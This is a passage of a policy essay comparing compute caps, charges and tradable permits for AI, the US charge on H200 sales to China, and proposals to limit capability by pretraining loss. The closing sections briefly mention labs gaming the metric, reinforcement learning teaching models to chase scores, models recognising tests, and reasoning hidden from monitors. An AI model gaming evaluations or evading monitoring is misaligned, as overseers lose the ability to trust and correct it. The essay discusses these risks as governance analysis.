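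A policy that needs such frequent correction should be easy to update. Pizer and Prest show that tradable permits can have an advantage here if companies may save them for later. When companies expect next year's allocation to be smaller, they save permits, and the price rises immediately. A planned tax increase does not change this year's rate. The American market in sulphur dioxide permits worked like this from 2004, when prices began to move with the debate over a rule that would not take effect until 2010.

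The same market also showed the drawback when the government began reconsidering the rule in 2006 and courts struck it down. The permit price eventually fell to zero, years before any new rule applied. Pizer and Prest conclude that a tax can be better than permits when politics, rather than new evidence, drives policy updates. US policy on chip sales to China changed repeatedly in 2025, so the price of permits for those sales would probably have been very unstable.

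*Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* (Weitzman, 2018) presents a model in which either a fixed price or a fixed quantity always beats permits that companies can move between periods. Pizer and Prest's result is more favourable to saved permits because their regulator can revise its policy between periods, while Weitzman's sets it once for both. Revision is the more realistic assumption for AI. But neither model covers the risk that a developer could save several years' worth of permits and use them on one enormous training run.

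### Who gets the money and who evades

Holding the lab to 750 chips creates a gap of $42,500 on each one, or about $32 million in total. The policy determines who gets it:

| Policy | Who receives the gap |
|---|---|
| Cap, with permitted chips at the normal price | The lab |
| Cap, with a single seller that can raise its price | The seller |
| Cap, with licences sold at auction | The state |
| Charge | The state |
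| Either policy, on smuggled chips | Smugglers and dealers, and sometimes the lab |

Whether a lab keeps the $32 million or pays it to the state affects capability as well as fairness, because a lab that keeps the money can spend it on researchers or better data. A cap and a charge that leave a lab with the same number of chips can therefore produce different capability-equivalent cuts.

At first, a smuggler can earn up to $42,500 per chip under either the cap or the charge. If buyers then become willing to pay $10,000 more per chip, the smuggler's margin rises to $52,500 under the cap but stays the same under the charge. Smugglers have little to gain from avoiding a small charge, since their losses from seizures could easily exceed it.

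Successful smuggling also affects a cap and a charge differently. If smugglers bring in 250 chips, the lab under the cap has 1,000 chips instead of 750. Under the charge, it buys 250 smuggled chips and 500 taxed ones, because a 751st chip still isn't worth the taxed price. The state loses about $10.6 million in revenue, but the lab gets no extra compute. Once smugglers can supply all 750 chips, their price, rather than the charge, determines how many the lab buys.

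The effect of a charge also depends on what it applies to. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) lists possible charges on electricity, FLOP and the tokens that companies sell. It cites a proposed tax of $0.052 per kilowatt-hour on data centres. An H100 that draws about 1.4 kilowatts around the clock, including its share of the server and cooling, would be taxed roughly $640 a year, or 2% of a $30,000 purchase price. Such a tax might encourage efficient cooling, but it would hardly reduce compute use. The paper also suggests a deposit that a developer would get back, with interest, if its model caused no safety problems for a set time. This would charge for harm instead of compute, but it would be little use against a disaster whose damage exceeded the deposit.

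### Tradable permits

With tradable permits, the government sets total compute and companies trade shares of it. Every company then faces the same permit price, so compute goes to those that value it most, as it would under a charge. Bornstein and Bedi propose such a system for AI to reduce emissions and help smaller companies compete, rather than to limit dangerous capabilities.

In their model, a company chooses how many operations to use, x, and how many permits to sell, y. A negative y means that it buys permits. It maximises

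−x^(−k) − ax + by, where x + y can't exceed its allocation F

The first term is the model's error, which falls as the company uses more compute, and k controls how quickly. The cost of an operation is a, and the price of a permit is b. Solving for x gives:

without permits: x = (k ÷ a)^(1/(k+1))

with permits: x = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

Companies therefore use less compute whenever permits have a price. If k is 1, a permit price equal to the cost of an operation reduces compute use by 29%, and a price three times that cost reduces it by 50%.

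The allocation F doesn't appear in the result, so doubling everyone's permits would let companies sell more of them but wouldn't change how much compute they used. This is because the model takes the permit price b as given, which makes it work exactly like a charge.

In a real market, the permit price adjusts until companies want to buy as many permits as others want to sell. For example, identical companies with k = 1 and a = 0.01 would each use 10 units of compute without the scheme. If each gets permits for 5 units, the price has to rise to 0.03. If each gets permits for 20, the price is zero and the scheme has no effect. Bornstein and Bedi also find that a company with a large enough allocation can be better off under the scheme than without it, but this can't be true of every company, because they can't all be sellers.

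The way they allocate permits loosens the cap further. Companies would get permits free, to discourage them from moving abroad, according to this rule:

operations covered = current operations × (benchmark energy per operation ÷ the company's energy per operation) × assistance factor

The assistance factor lets the government favour some companies, such as those that use clean power. If the factor is 1, a company that needs 20% less energy per operation than the benchmark gets permits for 125% of its current operations. More efficient chips would therefore let companies do more computing with the same permits. That makes sense as energy policy, but it would weaken a cap meant to limit capability.

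The scheme also exempts training, because Bornstein and Bedi fear that limiting it would harm research. A developer could train a model of any size and would need permits only to serve customers. The scheme would restrict how much work the developer's models could do, but it would affect the quality of its best model only if it left the developer with less revenue to spend on training.

### Combining a cap and a charge

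A government can also issue a fixed number of permits and sell more at a preset price. Suppose the lab gets 750 permits and can buy extra ones for $50,000 each. If demand is as expected, the lab buys none, because another chip is worth only $42,500 more than its market price. If each chip is worth $10,000 more than expected, the lab buys 250 extra permits and has 1,000 chips, compared with 750 under the plain cap and 1,750 under the plain charge.

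Pizer estimates that the best system of this kind would be only slightly better for the climate than the best tax. The system's main attraction is that the government can still choose who gets the initial permits. A badly chosen cap also does much less damage if companies can pay a high price to exceed it.

If the danger rises steeply with compute, though, a price ceiling stops limiting the number of chips when demand is unusually high, which is when a limit matters most. If each chip turned out to be worth $40,000 more than expected, the lab would buy permits until it had 4,000 chips. A charge combined with a fixed limit on quantity suits that danger better. With a charge of $42,500 and a limit of 1,500 chips, the lab could adjust its purchases to ordinary changes in demand but could not exceed 1,500. As Weitzman notes in the 2018 paper, a well-designed combination can't do worse than a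 pure price or quantity, since both are special cases of it, but the government has to choose two numbers instead of one.

### The 25% charge on H200 sales to China

The US has tried a combination of this kind on the H200. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), Nvidia had to bring the chips into the United States, where they faced a 25% tariff and third-party testing, before sending them to China. The volume limit described earlier, half of US sales, also applied. The tariff rate was about ten percentage points higher than the government's share of H20 sales, agreed in August 2025, according to BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026).

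Chinese companies ordered about 2 million H200s for 2026, worth more than $54 billion, even though the December announcement had already included the 25% charge. At about $27,000 per chip, the charge would be $6,750 if it applied to the full price. Nvidia had only 700,000 of the chips in stock.

Actual sales were far lower. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter ending 25 October, and then stopped shipping. That total covers several products from the same generation, so it represents at most about 89,000 H200s, or 4% of the number ordered. The government would have collected no more than about $600 million.

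A 25% charge can't explain a fall of that size. If Nvidia passed it on in full, demand would fall to 80% of its earlier level with an elasticity of 1, and to 64% with an elasticity of 2. It would fall to 4% only if the elasticity were about 14. The orders also came after the charge was announced, so buyers had presumably allowed for it.

China's own restrictions are a much better explanation. In January a person briefed on them told Reuters that the wording was so severe that it was "basically a ban for now", according to BGR. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that by November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. At $27,000 each they would be worth $16 billion, so most of them can't have been part of the $2.4 billion in reported sales. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips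 to China* (2026) reports that Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had largely refused delivery even before Nvidia stopped shipping.

UA.News' *Nvidia stops H200 chip sales in China* notes that leading Chinese labs could also use newer Nvidia chips outside China. Some might therefore not have bought the H200 even without a charge.

If Beijing had allowed imports, the American volume limit might have mattered more than the charge. Filling all 2 million orders would have required Nvidia to sell 4 million H200s to American customers, who could buy newer chips instead. The charge would then mainly have determined how Nvidia, its customers and the US government divided the money.

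An analyst could isolate the effect of the charge only if the rate changed while Beijing's rules and the volume limit stayed the same. Otherwise, the analyst could ask approved buyers how many chips they would order at rates of zero, 25% and 50%. Their answers would be less reliable than data on real purchases, but more informative than total sales in a year when Beijing was turning chips away.

### Limiting capability directly

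A limit on capability itself would avoid the problem of improving software. Jakub Pachocki's November 2026 proposal to measure progress by text prediction also included limits, which developers would commit not to cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The limits would rest partly on perplexity, whose logarithm is the pretraining loss:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

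OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for its latest models. If those figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%. Pachocki argues that these small improvements led to fluent conversation, then useful step-by-step reasoning, and then major advances in mathematics and cybersecurity.

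A limit on loss has a clear advantage over a compute cap. When algorithms improve, a developer reaches the limit with less compute, but the lowest loss allowed stays the same. A staff member of the evaluation group METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, considered perplexity much better than compute alone for this reason, but doubted that it was exactly the right metric.

Deciding where to put the limit would still be hard. Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reports that Pachocki acknowledged weaknesses, including that nobody knows the lowest loss a perfect model could achieve, because text is partly unpredictable. If that floor is 0.7, lowering the loss from 0.8 to 0.75 removes half of the remaining avoidable error, but if it is 0.5, the same step removes only a sixth. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports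 that Pachocki named no first limit and no date.

Kaplan, replying for Anthropic on 4 December, welcomed the data but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, so a limit of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 (0.876) and allowed the more capable o3 (0.902). According to IT之家, GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the capability index. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet rose from 130 to 140 with almost no change in loss.

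Kaplan also warned that labs could game the measure. Developers now have reason to report the lowest loss they can, but under a limit they would want their models to look worse. For example, a lab could leave out training data that resembles the test and add it later. A shared test on secret text would make this harder, though labs that divide text into tokens differently would still need a common way to compare scores.

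Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, much as limits on arithmetic speed led Nvidia to improve its chips' memory. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, and flawed rewards can teach it to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. Anthropic's automated tests give this concern some support, because its larger models had lower misalignment scores (2.67 for Fable 5.2, compared with 3.19 for Haiku 5.5). Holding back pretraining therefore might not make models safer. But Kaplan cautions that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which makes the scores harder to interpret.

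Limiting pretraining in particular could also keep models easier to monitor. Kaplan accepts that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning internally, without writing it down where a monitor could read it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want the first threshold to depend on how well developers can monitor their models. They would use perplexity alongside other evaluations, so the comparison of GPT-4.5 and o3 is a stronger objection to a limit on loss alone than to their proposal.

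Kaplan would combine capability tests on finished models with direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research, and auditors based inside the labs. Kaplan also suggests that labs wait for a set period before using a new frontier model to develop its successor. Researchers could keep working with older models during the wait, so the delay in capability wouldn't equal the length of the wait. To estimate the delay, an analyst would have to know how much faster the new model would have made the researchers' work.
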